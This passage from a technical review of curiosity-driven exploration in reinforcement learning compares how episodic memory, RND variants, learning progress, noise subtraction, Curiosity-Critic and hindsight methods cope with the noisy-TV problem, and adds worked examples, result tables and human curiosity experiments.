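2. The agent takes the 90th percentile of these scores, C. The maximum would make more sense in theory, but a single mistaken score could distort it.
3. The bonus is a(b − C), where a sets the scale and b is 0.5 for episodes of fixed length.
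4. If the bonus is above a threshold, the agent adds the observation to the memory.

With a = 1, the bonus is −0.4 for an observation that is almost certainly close to something in memory (C = 0.9) and 0.4 for a distant one (C = 0.1). The threshold in the last step is necessary because each observation is one step from the previous one, so if the agent stored them all, nothing would ever count as new. When episodes can vary in length, b is 1, so the bonus is never negative and the agent has no incentive to end the episode early.

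In randomly generated 3D mazes with very sparse rewards, Savinov and colleagues' agent reached the goal at least twice as often as one using ICM. With no task reward, it covered at least four times as much area. They did not compare their method with RND, so these results don't show which of the two explores better.

The argument about the remote control also depends on what the network has learned. If the set of channels is fixed, the network can learn from experience that any channel is one step from any other. But when the television shows endless new pictures, the network would have to recognise that a picture it has never seen comes from the television.

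### Remembering earlier surprises

Le and colleagues keep the prediction error but reward the agent only if the error itself is unusual. RND normally reduces the difference between its two lists of numbers to a single number, its size. Differences of (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are the same size, so they earn the same bonus even though they point in different directions. Le and colleagues call the whole list of differences the surprise and train a second system to reconstruct it, using the reconstruction error as the bonus.

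The system has two kinds of memory. One holds the last 128 surprises from the current episode, so the agent gets less reward for a repeated surprise. The other is an autoencoder, which learns patterns of surprise across many episodes. White noise has no pattern to remember, but the autoencoder can still reach a small error by learning to copy its input to its output. Le and colleagues argue that copying surprises is easier than copying images, because surprises vary less.

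In the maze with the television, RND with this memory achieved an average task return of about 0.9, where reaching the red box is worth 1. This was about 25% higher than plain RND, but only slightly higher than the 0.85 that PPO achieved with no bonus. The memory therefore recovered most of the return that RND had lost to the television. White noise still earned a higher bonus than anything else the researchers measured, so the memory did not fully remove the incentive to seek out noise.

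The memory also helped where there was no television. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles, RND's average return, multiplied by 100, rose from −13.6 to 70.8. In a lava-crossing task, it rose from 25.0 to 71.1, still below the 78.0 that PPO scored without a curiosity bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score after 50 million frames rose from 2,475 to 5,187. It reached about 10,000 after 200 million frames, exceeding the 2018 result with about a tenth as much experience. The memory added only about 7% to the training time.

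### Recent variants

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) builds on the link between RND and random priors. Its method, DEVOTE, replaces the single random target with a distribution of random priors and constrains the exploration networks so that they can keep learning as the bonus changes. Both changes proved important for reliable exploration across environments. Their importance may help explain why seemingly small choices in an RND implementation can have large effects.

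*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several predictors to imitate random value functions and uses the largest prediction error as the bonus. Each function's output for a state and action equals a random reward plus the discounted average of its outputs at the next step, so an error at the next step contributes to the bonus for the action that leads there. The bonus also reflects the randomness of the transition, which RND ignores. That could be useful in a random environment, but it doesn't in itself make the bonus immune to a noisy television.

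*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) also applies RND to a language model being trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The two networks receive the language model's internal features instead of game frames, and features from several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than those from the last layer alone. The method, ExpDis, alternates rounds of exploration and ordinary training on correct answers. With the same computing budget, it outperformed the standard algorithm DAPO, and several alternating rounds worked better than one. A language model can always produce text it has never produced before, so a novelty bonus could reward nonsense. The researchers therefore tested abilities that the training problems did not cover, to see how much rewarding exploration had weakened them.

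## Learning progress: rewarding the fall in error

Prediction-error curiosity and RND both reward the size of an error. Learning progress rewards the fall in an error as the model learns:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

An agent earns no reward in a mastered corridor because its error stays low, and none from watching television static because its error stays high. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes two similar agents with nothing to learn, one that always stays in the dark and one that sits in front of a screen of white noise.

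The subtraction works because the noise floor is part of both errors. Suppose the floor is 0.25 and the error above it falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The agent measures 0.35 and then 0.31, and the difference of 0.04 comes entirely from learning. The agent doesn't need to know the floor or its cause. In principle, this handles every hard case, including the remote control, the endless new pictures and the bunch of keys, because each stops producing reward once the model stops improving. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call learning progress the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem.

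An agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber (2010) imagines red boxes that contain learnable patterns and blue boxes that contain white noise. The best policy is to open the next unopened red box. Measuring the error correctly before and after learning is the hard part.

### Testing a model on what it has just learned

The simplest measurement needs only one experience. The agent predicts an outcome, observes it, trains on it once and then predicts the same outcome again. Bhaskara and Wang write this version of Schmidhuber's 1991 idea as

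iₜ = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

where θₜ is the model before the training step, θₜ₊₁ is the model after it, and both errors are for the same transition.

The one-pixel television shows how an agent can overestimate its progress by measuring it on the flip it has just trained on. If the model predicts the average of the flips so far, its expected squared error on a new flip is 0.2750 after 10 flips and 0.2727 after 11, an improvement of only 0.0023. But if the agent measures the error on the eleventh flip before and after training on it, the error falls by 0.048 on average, which is 21 times as much. Training moves the prediction towards that flip, which hardly helps the model predict the next one.

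With a running average, each new flip changes the prediction less than the last, so the false progress slowly fades. Neural networks often train with a constant step size instead. If each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest flip, the squared error on that flip falls by 19%. The squared error before each update settles at an average of 0.263, so the television appears to yield 0.05 of progress per flip on average, forever, although the model is no longer improving.

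In the corridor, the error starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with every visit, so the progress is 0.1 on the first visit, 0.053 on the seventh and 0.048 on the eighth. The agent therefore prefers the television after 7 visits. This took 14 visits when the bonus was the raw prediction error, so rewarding badly measured progress can be worse than rewarding the error itself.

Bhaskara and Wang write that the one-step bonus naturally fades for unlearnable transitions as training proceeds, but the example shows that it may not if the step size stays constant. Oudeyer and colleagues objected in 2007 that the method works only for slow learners. A model that memorises each example has no error on it afterwards, so its apparent progress equals its whole prediction error, and the agent is back to ordinary prediction-error curiosity.

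Testing the model on a new flip removes the bias but not the random variation. After 10 flips, the squared error on a single new flip has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The agent would need nearly 5,000 new flips to estimate the average error to within 0.0023, the size of the improvement it is trying to detect.

### Comparing similar experiences

Averaging over many experiences reduces the random variation, but the experiences have to be comparable. Some early systems compared a robot's recent errors with its slightly older ones, regardless of what it had been doing. If a robot stops trying to grip an object, where its average error is 0.8, and starts moving its head, where the average is 0.2, it appears to have made progress of 0.6 without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would learn to keep switching activities.

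Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, groups similar situations into regions. It starts with one region and splits any region that collects too many examples. Each split divides the examples at some value of one sensor or motor variable, chosen to make the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, which the robot measures on new experiences. The region's learning progress is

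average error 15 experiences ago − average error now

with each average taken over about 25 errors. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress recently, but sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. The toy responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made it move at random, much like a remote control for a noisy TV. Another made it jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheels. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy sounds, and later moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely chose the sounds that produced random movement.

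On the sounds that stopped the toy, the curious robot's predictions reached their final accuracy about 2.6 times as fast as those of a robot acting at random, on average over 100 repetitions. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious one spent its time on easy sounds. Going from easy to hard may be useful for a robot with a lifetime to learn, but here it delayed learning for about 3,000 actions.

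### Progress with a guarantee

*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) combines learning progress with a standard algorithm called R-MAX. R-MAX treats every action in every state as earning the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times. If that number is large enough, then with high probability the number of steps on which the agent acts much worse than the best policy grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But Lopes and colleagues calculate that the required number of trials exceeds a million under conservative settings for 10 states and 5 actions.

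They replace the visit count with an estimate of progress. For each recorded outcome, the method fits the model to all the other outcomes and calculates the surprisal of the one it left out. The average, CV, is a fair estimate of the model's error because the model is never tested on an outcome it has learned from. The progress from the last k outcomes is then

ζ̂ = CV(all data except the last k) − CV(all data)

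The experiments used k = 10. An action counts as known once its estimated progress falls below a threshold. Both averages include the entropy of the outcome, which cancels in expectation.

Lopes and colleagues proved that in an unchanging environment with a finite number of states, expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of observations. The running average at the television follows the same pattern, since one more flip brings progress of 0.25/(n(n + 1)). Lopes and colleagues also proved that their version of R-MAX has the same kind of guarantee as the original.

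The method adds a safety margin to the estimated progress, and the margin as printed can bring noise back into the bonus. The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the individual surprisals, which does not shrink as data accumulate. At a door that opens nine times out of ten, the surprisal is 0.11 when the door opens and 2.30 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation stays near 0.66 even after the agent has learned the probabilities. If the threshold is lower than the margin, the door never counts as known. A fair coin doesn't cause this problem because both outcomes have the same surprisal. Dividing the variance by the number of observations, as is usual for an average, would make the margin shrink.

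In a grid world with 25 states, the progress-based algorithms did nearly as well as R-MAX and a Bayesian method with correct prior information. When the prior information was wrong, only the progress-based algorithms found the best policy. They also recovered when actions in one state along the best route began to have different effects after 900 steps, while the other two methods did not.

These results are averages over 20 runs, but Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024), in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, could reproduce only some of them. The original paper left out details of the procedure, so they tried several interpretations and optimised the parameters for each. The partial failure may therefore reflect poor documentation more than a faulty method, but it still weakens the experiments as evidence.

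### Old models, slow signals and late starts

A more direct way to measure progress is to keep a copy of the old model. The agent tests the old and new models on the same new transition before training on it, then subtracts the new model's error from the old model's. Both errors are measured against the same random outcome, so much of the noise cancels. However, the agent has to store another network and make a second prediction at every step.

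Averaging past errors avoids the copy but delays the signal. If each average covers 25 experiences and the two are offset by 15, the agent needs about 40 experiences in a new region before it can compare two full averages. By then, the error in the example corridor would be below 2% of its starting value. The averages would also keep falling for a while after learning stopped, so the agent would stay in the region too long.

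Tasks where progress starts late are harder to handle. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can't learn to repair a cupboard until it knows how to handle tools. Until then its error is high and flat, as it would be for static, and the agent can't tell from the error curve alone that progress will come later. Random actions can help the agent return to such a task. For the robot with the toy, the error at first rose in a region that mixed random movement with learnable behaviour. Occasional random actions gave the robot enough examples to split that region, and the error in the learnable part then began to fall.

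Errors can also rise because the environment changes or the model forgets. Progress is then negative, and the bonus pushes the agent away from what it needs to relearn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend rewarding rises and falls in error equally. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task.

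Absolute values make accurate measurement more important, though. If random variation makes the measured progress at a television alternate between +0.02 and −0.02, the ordinary bonus averages zero, but the absolute value is always 0.02, so the agent would be rewarded for watching indefinitely.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues developed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) to avoid both storing the old model and testing a model on what it has just learned. It uses two networks. The dynamics model, f, is a forward model, and the error model, g, predicts how large an error the previous version of f would have made.

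LPM measures errors on a logarithmic scale:

εₜ = log(‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ)‖² / d)

Here oₜ is the observation, aₜ is the action and d is the number of values in an observation, so the expression in brackets is the mean squared error. The bonus is the expected log error of the previous model minus the actual log error of the current one:

iₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

If the error model's output corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.40 and the current model's error is 0.30, the bonus is log(0.40/0.30), or 0.29.

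1. The agent acts and observes the result.
2. It calculates the dynamics model's log error on this new transition.
3. It saves the transition in a replay buffer. It also saves the observation, action and log error in a queue of fixed size, which drops its oldest entry when full.
4. It calculates the bonus, or uses zero if the queue is not yet full.
5. It adds the weighted bonus to the extrinsic reward and updates the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.
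6. Every N steps, it trains the dynamics model on the replay buffer and the error model on the queue.

The errors in the queue date from before the latest update, so the error model learns how well an earlier dynamics model predicted. How much earlier depends on the settings. In the test with handwritten digits, the queue held 100 entries and the networks updated at every step, so the method probably compared the current model with a mixture of many past models.

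The agent calculates each error before training on the transition, which avoids the false progress at the one-pixel television. The bonus still varies randomly because it compares an expected error with a single actual error. For an unpredictable transition, the bonus should fluctuate around zero, and the policy has to average out the fluctuations. Running an old model on the same transition would cancel more of this variation.

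The logarithm also makes the bonus depend on the proportional fall in error. A fall from 1 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.01 to 0.005 both earn 0.69. In the example corridor, where each visit reduces the error by a tenth, every visit would earn 0.105 however small the error had become. The bonus would fade only when the error stopped shrinking at that rate, which in practice happens when the model gets close to its noise floor. An agent could spend a long time making tiny improvements before then.

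### What the theorems prove

Hou and colleagues compare the bonus with information gain, which measures how much new data change the model's beliefs about its parameters. In their main theorem, they assume that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error, and prove that the bonus is at least 1/c times the information gain, where c is a positive constant. With one further condition, they prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

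They describe the bonus as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem does not show that the two rise and fall together. Suppose c is 1. One transition could have an information gain of 1 and a bonus of 3, while another has an information gain of 2 and a bonus of 2. Both satisfy the theorem, but the agent would prefer the first, which has half the information gain.

The theorem's bonus also differs from the algorithm's. It uses the new model's error on the data the model was just fitted to, so it can never be negative. The algorithm's bonus can be negative because it uses the error on a new transition.

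Hou and colleagues use another theorem to argue that the error model is necessary. They say that if the agent used a single old model instead, the bonus could be negative even when the information gain was positive. Their proof requires an old model that fits the data better than the new one. This is impossible if the new model is the best-fitting one, which they say they use in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the error model is necessary, though the error model does save the agent from storing an old network.

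### Results with digits, mazes and games

On the noisy MNIST test, LPM gave similar bonuses for the predictable and random digits from the start, and both bonuses reached about zero after roughly 150 training steps. The test included only two baselines. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-subtracting method took about 400 steps and gave larger bonuses for the random digits until then. EDT, which rewards observations that are far in time from anything in the agent's memory of the episode, gave larger bonuses for the random digits throughout.

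Hou and colleagues then counted how many of 2,176 states each agent visited in a 3D maze of three rooms, averaging over 10 runs. The agents received no task reward. With a wall of static in the middle room, LPM visited the most states, at 1,434. It also visited the most, at 1,340, when the idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, EDT visited the most, at 1,276.

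LPM had the highest overall average coverage in the three mazes, 1,347.6 states, which was 7.6% above the next-best method's. Contrary to the text, it did not have the highest coverage in every maze. Its average implies that it reached about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than EDT.

The MountainCar comparison covered more methods. In it, an extra action replaced the car's position and velocity with random numbers. EME is another bonus based on distances between states.

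| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

LPM lost the least coverage when Hou and colleagues added noise, but disagreement, EDT, EME and inverse-dynamics features all covered more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead in the noisy version is also uncertain because its coverage varied by about 15 percentage points across five runs.

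For the Atari tests, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game. In the noisy versions, choosing either one replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero in the noisy version.

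In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. LPM's bonus faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered an unfamiliar area, as a learning-progress bonus should. This suggests that LPM's resistance to noise doesn't come from just giving very small bonuses.

### Do people follow learning progress?

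Hou and colleagues took the idea for LPM from research on people. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied 382 people playing an online guessing game. In each round, the player saw a monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. The answer followed a rule in three of the families, with some rules harder than others, and was random in the fourth. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players chose which family to play for 250 rounds.

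Ten and colleagues modelled these choices using a player's percentage of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with a family and the change in that percentage between the earlier and later of those rounds. A model with both quantities predicted choices better than a model with either one alone, and was the best model for over 70% of players. Among players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those whose choices depended mainly on their error rate. The players who followed progress also had a weaker preference for the random family.

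This is good evidence that people notice their progress, but weaker evidence that they generally seek it. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 for players told to learn and 0.08 for the others, and the standard deviation was over 0.6 in both groups. Many players therefore tended to avoid families where they were improving. Ten and colleagues also grouped players by the choices they had made, so the difference in mastery could have another cause.

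People also played the random family, which took up 36.9% of free rounds for players told to learn and 23.4% for players without that instruction. One likely reason for the difference is that the instructions asked players to learn about all four families and announced a test, which implied that each family had something to learn. An agent that relied only on measured progress would not have had this expectation.

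Two other experiments found that both learning progress and novelty guide exploration. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there, and they chose the next one based partly on expected progress and partly on how new it looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found similar preferences in 102 children playing a touchscreen game.

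In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people with something like a noisy TV that they could control. The 57 participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking on discs, looking for pictures worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. At one point in the network, a disc led to a random picture from a set of 50. From any picture in that set, two discs led to another random picture from the set, and the third always led back.

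Each participant had to find a reward five times and found the same reward picture each time, because the other two were almost impossible to reach, though nobody knew this. Those whose picture was worth 2 francs kept searching for just as long in later rounds and spent much of that time among the random pictures. They had a reason to look for a better reward, but some people who had already found the 4-franc picture also explored the random pictures, even though there was nothing better to find. Poor memory doesn't easily explain this, as 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the entire route to the reward.

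Modirshanechi and colleagues compared learning models with an intrinsic reward for novelty, information gain or surprise, and one with no intrinsic reward. Novelty, measured by how rarely a participant had seen a picture, explained participants' choices best, followed by information gain. They expect the result to apply to learning progress too because, like information gain, it vanishes once there is nothing left to learn, but they did not test it separately. They describe their model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that it shows how people decide.

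These results may differ from those of Ten and colleagues largely because the tasks had different purposes. The monster game rewarded players only with better predictions, while the picture network paid them for finding the right place. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier experiment in which novelty also explained exploration best, but it suggests that people asked to draw the most accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty instead.

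## Subtracting the unpredictable part of the error

Learning progress cancels the noise floor without measuring it. A more direct approach is to estimate the floor for each transition and pay only for error above it:

iₜ = error on this transition − estimated noise floor of this transition

At the one-pixel television, the error and the floor are both 0.25, so the bonus is 0. The corridor's floor is 0, so the agent still receives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.9 on the second, and so on. If the estimates are right, the television never gives a larger bonus than the corridor.

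Unlike learning progress, this bonus depends on how much the agent has left to learn rather than how fast it is learning. The household robot that isn't yet ready to repair a cupboard makes no learning progress, but a correct noise floor would be low, so the robot would still earn a bonus for trying. The drawback is that the agent earns more in total from things it learns slowly. If the error in a second corridor fell by a hundredth with every visit instead of a tenth, its bonuses would add up to 100 instead of 10.

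### Predicting the variance

Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their noise-subtracting agents Aleatoric Mapping Agents (AMAs). An AMA's forward model has two outputs for each pixel of the next observation: a best guess, μ, and a variance, σ², which estimates the average squared distance between the guess and the truth. Both depend on the current observation and action, so the variance can be high in front of a television and low in a corridor. For a pixel whose true value is y, the loss is

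(y − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ²

A higher predicted variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, so it reduces the loss only where errors are large. If the average squared error on a pixel is E, the loss is lowest at σ² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the predicted variance therefore approaches the average squared error, which equals the noise floor once the best guess can no longer improve.

The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance, summed over all pixels:

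iₜ = ‖xₜ₊₁ − μ‖² − η Σσ²

With η = 1, the reward from the one-pixel television is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With η = 2, it is −0.25, so the agent avoids the television. The agent would also tend to avoid other randomness, including a door that opens on a coin flip and has unexplored rooms behind it.

Even when the bonus for a random event averages zero, it varies from one try to the next. Consider a door that opens nine times out of ten. The best guess is 0.9 and the variance is 0.09, so the bonus is −0.08 when the door opens and 0.72 when it stays shut. If the designer replaces negative bonuses with zero, the average rises from 0 to 0.072, which is 80% of the average bonus from raw prediction error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues clipped bonuses this way in MiniGrid to compensate for overestimated variances, but they did not do so in the video games. Clipping should do less harm with large images, because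 independent fluctuations in many pixels partly cancel.

### How the agents explored

In MiniGrid, AMAs visited almost as many states with action-triggered noise as without it, in both the four-room and six-room layouts. RND explored well only when the noise was absent.

In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the agents received no game reward, and η was 2. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that AMAs coped with the random photographs better than every other method they tested. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than AMAs, which were predicting raw pixels. When uniform static replaced the photographs in Mario, AMAs were the only agents that did not fail badly. The AMAs' score fell slightly late in training, but so did the scores of other curious agents, probably because little was left to discover.

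The results depended heavily on λ:

| Test | η | λ | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 1 | 10 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 0.1 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 10 | 1,092 | 451 |

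In theory, λ = 1 gives the correct variance, but in MiniGrid it left the agent almost completely trapped. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which make the network predict too little variance, and they used λ = 0.1 in their main experiments there. In Mario, λ = 10, which subtracts the least, gave the best result without noise and the worst with it, so protecting against noise may reduce exploration somewhat when there is no noise. A designer who doesn't know how noisy an environment is would find it hard to choose λ.

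In an independent MountainCar comparison by Hou and colleagues, however, AMAs had the lowest coverage of the seven methods, even without noise.

In Bank Heist, the reshuffled banks trap some prediction-error agents. An AMA that predicted pixels unexpectedly learned that if it robbed no banks, the police would not chase it and it could drive around the maze undisturbed. Some of its episodes outlasted the 10 million steps of training. Of the five runs, two covered the maze well, two covered it extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

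The method also has a link to neuroscience. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan had proposed that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals expected uncertainty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that it signals randomness specifically, and propose an experiment with rodents in a virtual corridor. Responding in one zone would move the animal to a fixed position, and responding in another would move it to a random one. If acetylcholine signals randomness, its level should stay high in the random zone however well the animal knows the task, whereas if it signals ignorance, its level should fall in both zones as the animal learns the task.

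### Estimating the error that will remain

Curiosity-Critic, the method Bhaskara and Wang proposed in 2026, starts from a different goal, which is to make the model accurate on everything the agent has visited. The ideal reward after each training step would be the total fall in the model's error over all past transitions. Measuring this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step, which soon takes too much computation.

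Over a whole training run, though, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 1.0 when the agent visits it, then 0.7, then 0.4, and finally 0.3 at the end of training. The improvements are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, which is just the first error minus the last. If the discount factor is 1, the same cancellation works for every visit, and the total reward is

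Σₜ [e(θₜ) − e(θ_end)]

where θₜ is the model at step t, θ_end is the model at the end of training, and both errors are for the transition visited at step t. Bhaskara and Wang replace the final error with the average error of a fully trained model, θ∞, which gives the bonus

iₜ = e(θₜ) − E[e(θ∞)]

With a discount factor below 1, the corresponding sum is only an upper bound on the total improvement. The rearrangement also means that the agent gets credit at the time of the visit for improvement that may come much later, whereas the ideal reward gives credit for each improvement as it happens.

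The second term is the noise floor. Two older bonuses are special cases that estimate the floor more crudely. Raw prediction error, in pixels or in inverse-dynamics features, sets it to zero, and one-step improvement sets it to the error after one more training step.

Curiosity-Critic estimates the floor with a small additional network, the critic. Each step of training goes as follows.

1. The agent measures the model's error on the new observation.
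2. The model trains on that observation.
3. The agent measures the error again, and the critic trains to predict this second error from the state and action.
4. The bonus is the first error minus the critic's updated prediction.

The critic combines evidence from many visits and from similar places, so a single random outcome affects it less than it affects one-step improvement. Bhaskara and Wang also point out that if the critic's estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent keeps earning a bonus there and returns, and the extra visits correct the estimate. But if the estimate for a learnable place is too high, the mistake can persist, because the agent has no incentive to return and neither the critic nor the model gets the data it needs. Random moves, which made up 30% of the agent's choices in the experiment, reduce this risk.

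Bhaskara and Wang tested the critic in their half-noisy grid world. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual patterns in the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Critic given the true noise floor | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Neural-network critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
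| Random exploration | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 | 32.2% |

Every run with the neural-network critic ended with a lower error than every random run. With that critic, the average error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 25,300 for the critic with separate estimates and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The critic with separate estimates spent less time in the learnable half than random exploration did, but its model learned that half better, so the share of time spent there can't fully explain the results.

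Bhaskara and Wang describe the test as "deliberately a toy", and its noise is unusually easy to handle. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every noisy pixel, every random pattern is exactly √50 away from the prediction, so the critic has to learn only one constant for the whole noisy half. They also replace negative bonuses with zero, which does no harm when the error is constant but would cause problems at the door that opens nine times out of ten. They left out methods based on disagreement among several models because they wanted to compare bonuses that need only one model, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

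### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight*, by Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, removes the noise without estimating its size. In their example, a player bets that a die will land on 6 and loses, which nobody could have predicted with certainty. Someone who knows the rules can work out afterwards that the die landed on some number from 1 to 5, which fully explains the loss. Someone who doesn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even after seeing the die, and still has something to learn. The agent should therefore earn a bonus for outcomes that its model can't explain even with hindsight.

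Any random transition can be expressed as a fixed rule with a hidden random input:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, zₜ₊₁)

Here z stands for everything about the outcome that the agent could not have foreseen, such as the roll of the die. The method learns z and f with three networks. A generator takes the whole transition, including the outcome, and produces z as a list of 256 numbers. A reconstructor takes the state, the action and z, and is trained to reproduce the outcome. Its squared error makes up almost all of the bonus. A third network detects whether z is related to the state and action, and the generator is penalized if it is.

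Without the penalty, z could copy the outcome, so the reconstruction error would fall to zero everywhere and the agent would have no reason to explore. With the penalty, z can contain the coin flip at the television, which is independent of the agent's position and actions, but not the appearance of the next corridor cell, which depends on the agent's position. The television's bonus therefore disappears, while the corridor's bonus lasts until the reconstructor has learned the corridor.

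Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight on the penalty, the bonus is never smaller than the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. They also prove that the bonus is zero for the best possible networks. Surprisal is also never smaller than the divergence, but it doesn't fall to zero because the entropy always remains. The second result assumes that the networks can represent the right solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

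"Curiosity in Hindsight" added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, which predicts its own learned features, and tested both versions in a small maze with four moving blocks and no task reward. Without noise, both got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, the original agent rarely got beyond the first two. When the "do nothing" action filled the view with random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly. The hindsight version explored the whole maze in both cases. RND handled the randomly moving blocks but did much worse when the agent could trigger the pixels.

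In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward, the original agent stopped making progress almost immediately, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the protection against noise did not visibly hurt performance here. These results come from three runs each. In a wider test, hindsight helped in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games, but each game had only one run.

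The method depends on keeping predictable information out of z. Jarrett and colleagues checked this in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions by training separate networks to predict the outcome from different inputs. The error was largest with z alone, smaller with the state and action, and smallest with all three. They conclude that some predictable information leaks into z but the penalty removes much of it. Even a small leak could matter in this game, because the room number alone determines most of the screen.

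If z is too short to describe all the noise, some of the noise stays in the bonus, and if it is very long, training may be slower. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers in every environment without tuning the length. They also suggest that z could absorb errors that arise because the model is too weak for some part of the world. That might stop a robot from playing with a bunch of keys forever, although they did not test such cases separately.

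### When ignorance looks like noise

All of these methods need to distinguish noise from ignorance, and early in training the two can look the same. A model that gives a door a 50% chance of opening may have learned that the door is random, or it may not have learned anything about the door yet. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a predicted probability doesn't show which is true.

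An AMA's variance output has the same limitation because it learns from the model's current errors, whatever their cause. Suppose its estimate for the corridor is always the error from the previous visit. On the second visit the error is 0.9 and the estimate is 1, so the bonus is −0.1. A learning-progress agent that compared the same two errors would receive +0.1. In this example, the AMA's penalty is largest where the model is improving fastest. A new place can still get a bonus if the network predicts little variance there, but the loss does not control how the variance output generalises to new places.

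Curiosity-Critic has a similar problem. The true floor in the learnable half of the grid is zero, but Bhaskara and Wang found that the critic's estimate there rose for about the first 500 steps, following the model's errors, which were still large. They emphasise that the critic's estimate for the noisy half was within 5% of the true floor by step 400. But an untrained model's error on the learnable half is about 7.1, almost the same as the noisy half's floor of 7.07, so an early estimate near 7 doesn't show that the critic could already tell the two halves apart.

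Treating learnable error as noise can also stop a model from learning. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks to fit a sine wave with very little noise. A network trained with ordinary squared error reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates. One trained with the loss that AMAs use (at λ = 1) still fit poorly after 10 million updates and modeled much of the wave as noise.

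The cause is the division by σ². If the predicted variance is 1 in one region and 0.01 in another, the same error changes the best guess 100 times as strongly in the second region. Training therefore mostly improves predictions that are already good. Errors elsewhere stay large, which keeps the predicted variance high there. In a dataset of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the poorly predicted examples were the most important ones, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. A curious robot trained with this loss might mistake its first contacts with an object for noise, and the subtraction would then remove its incentive to touch the object again.

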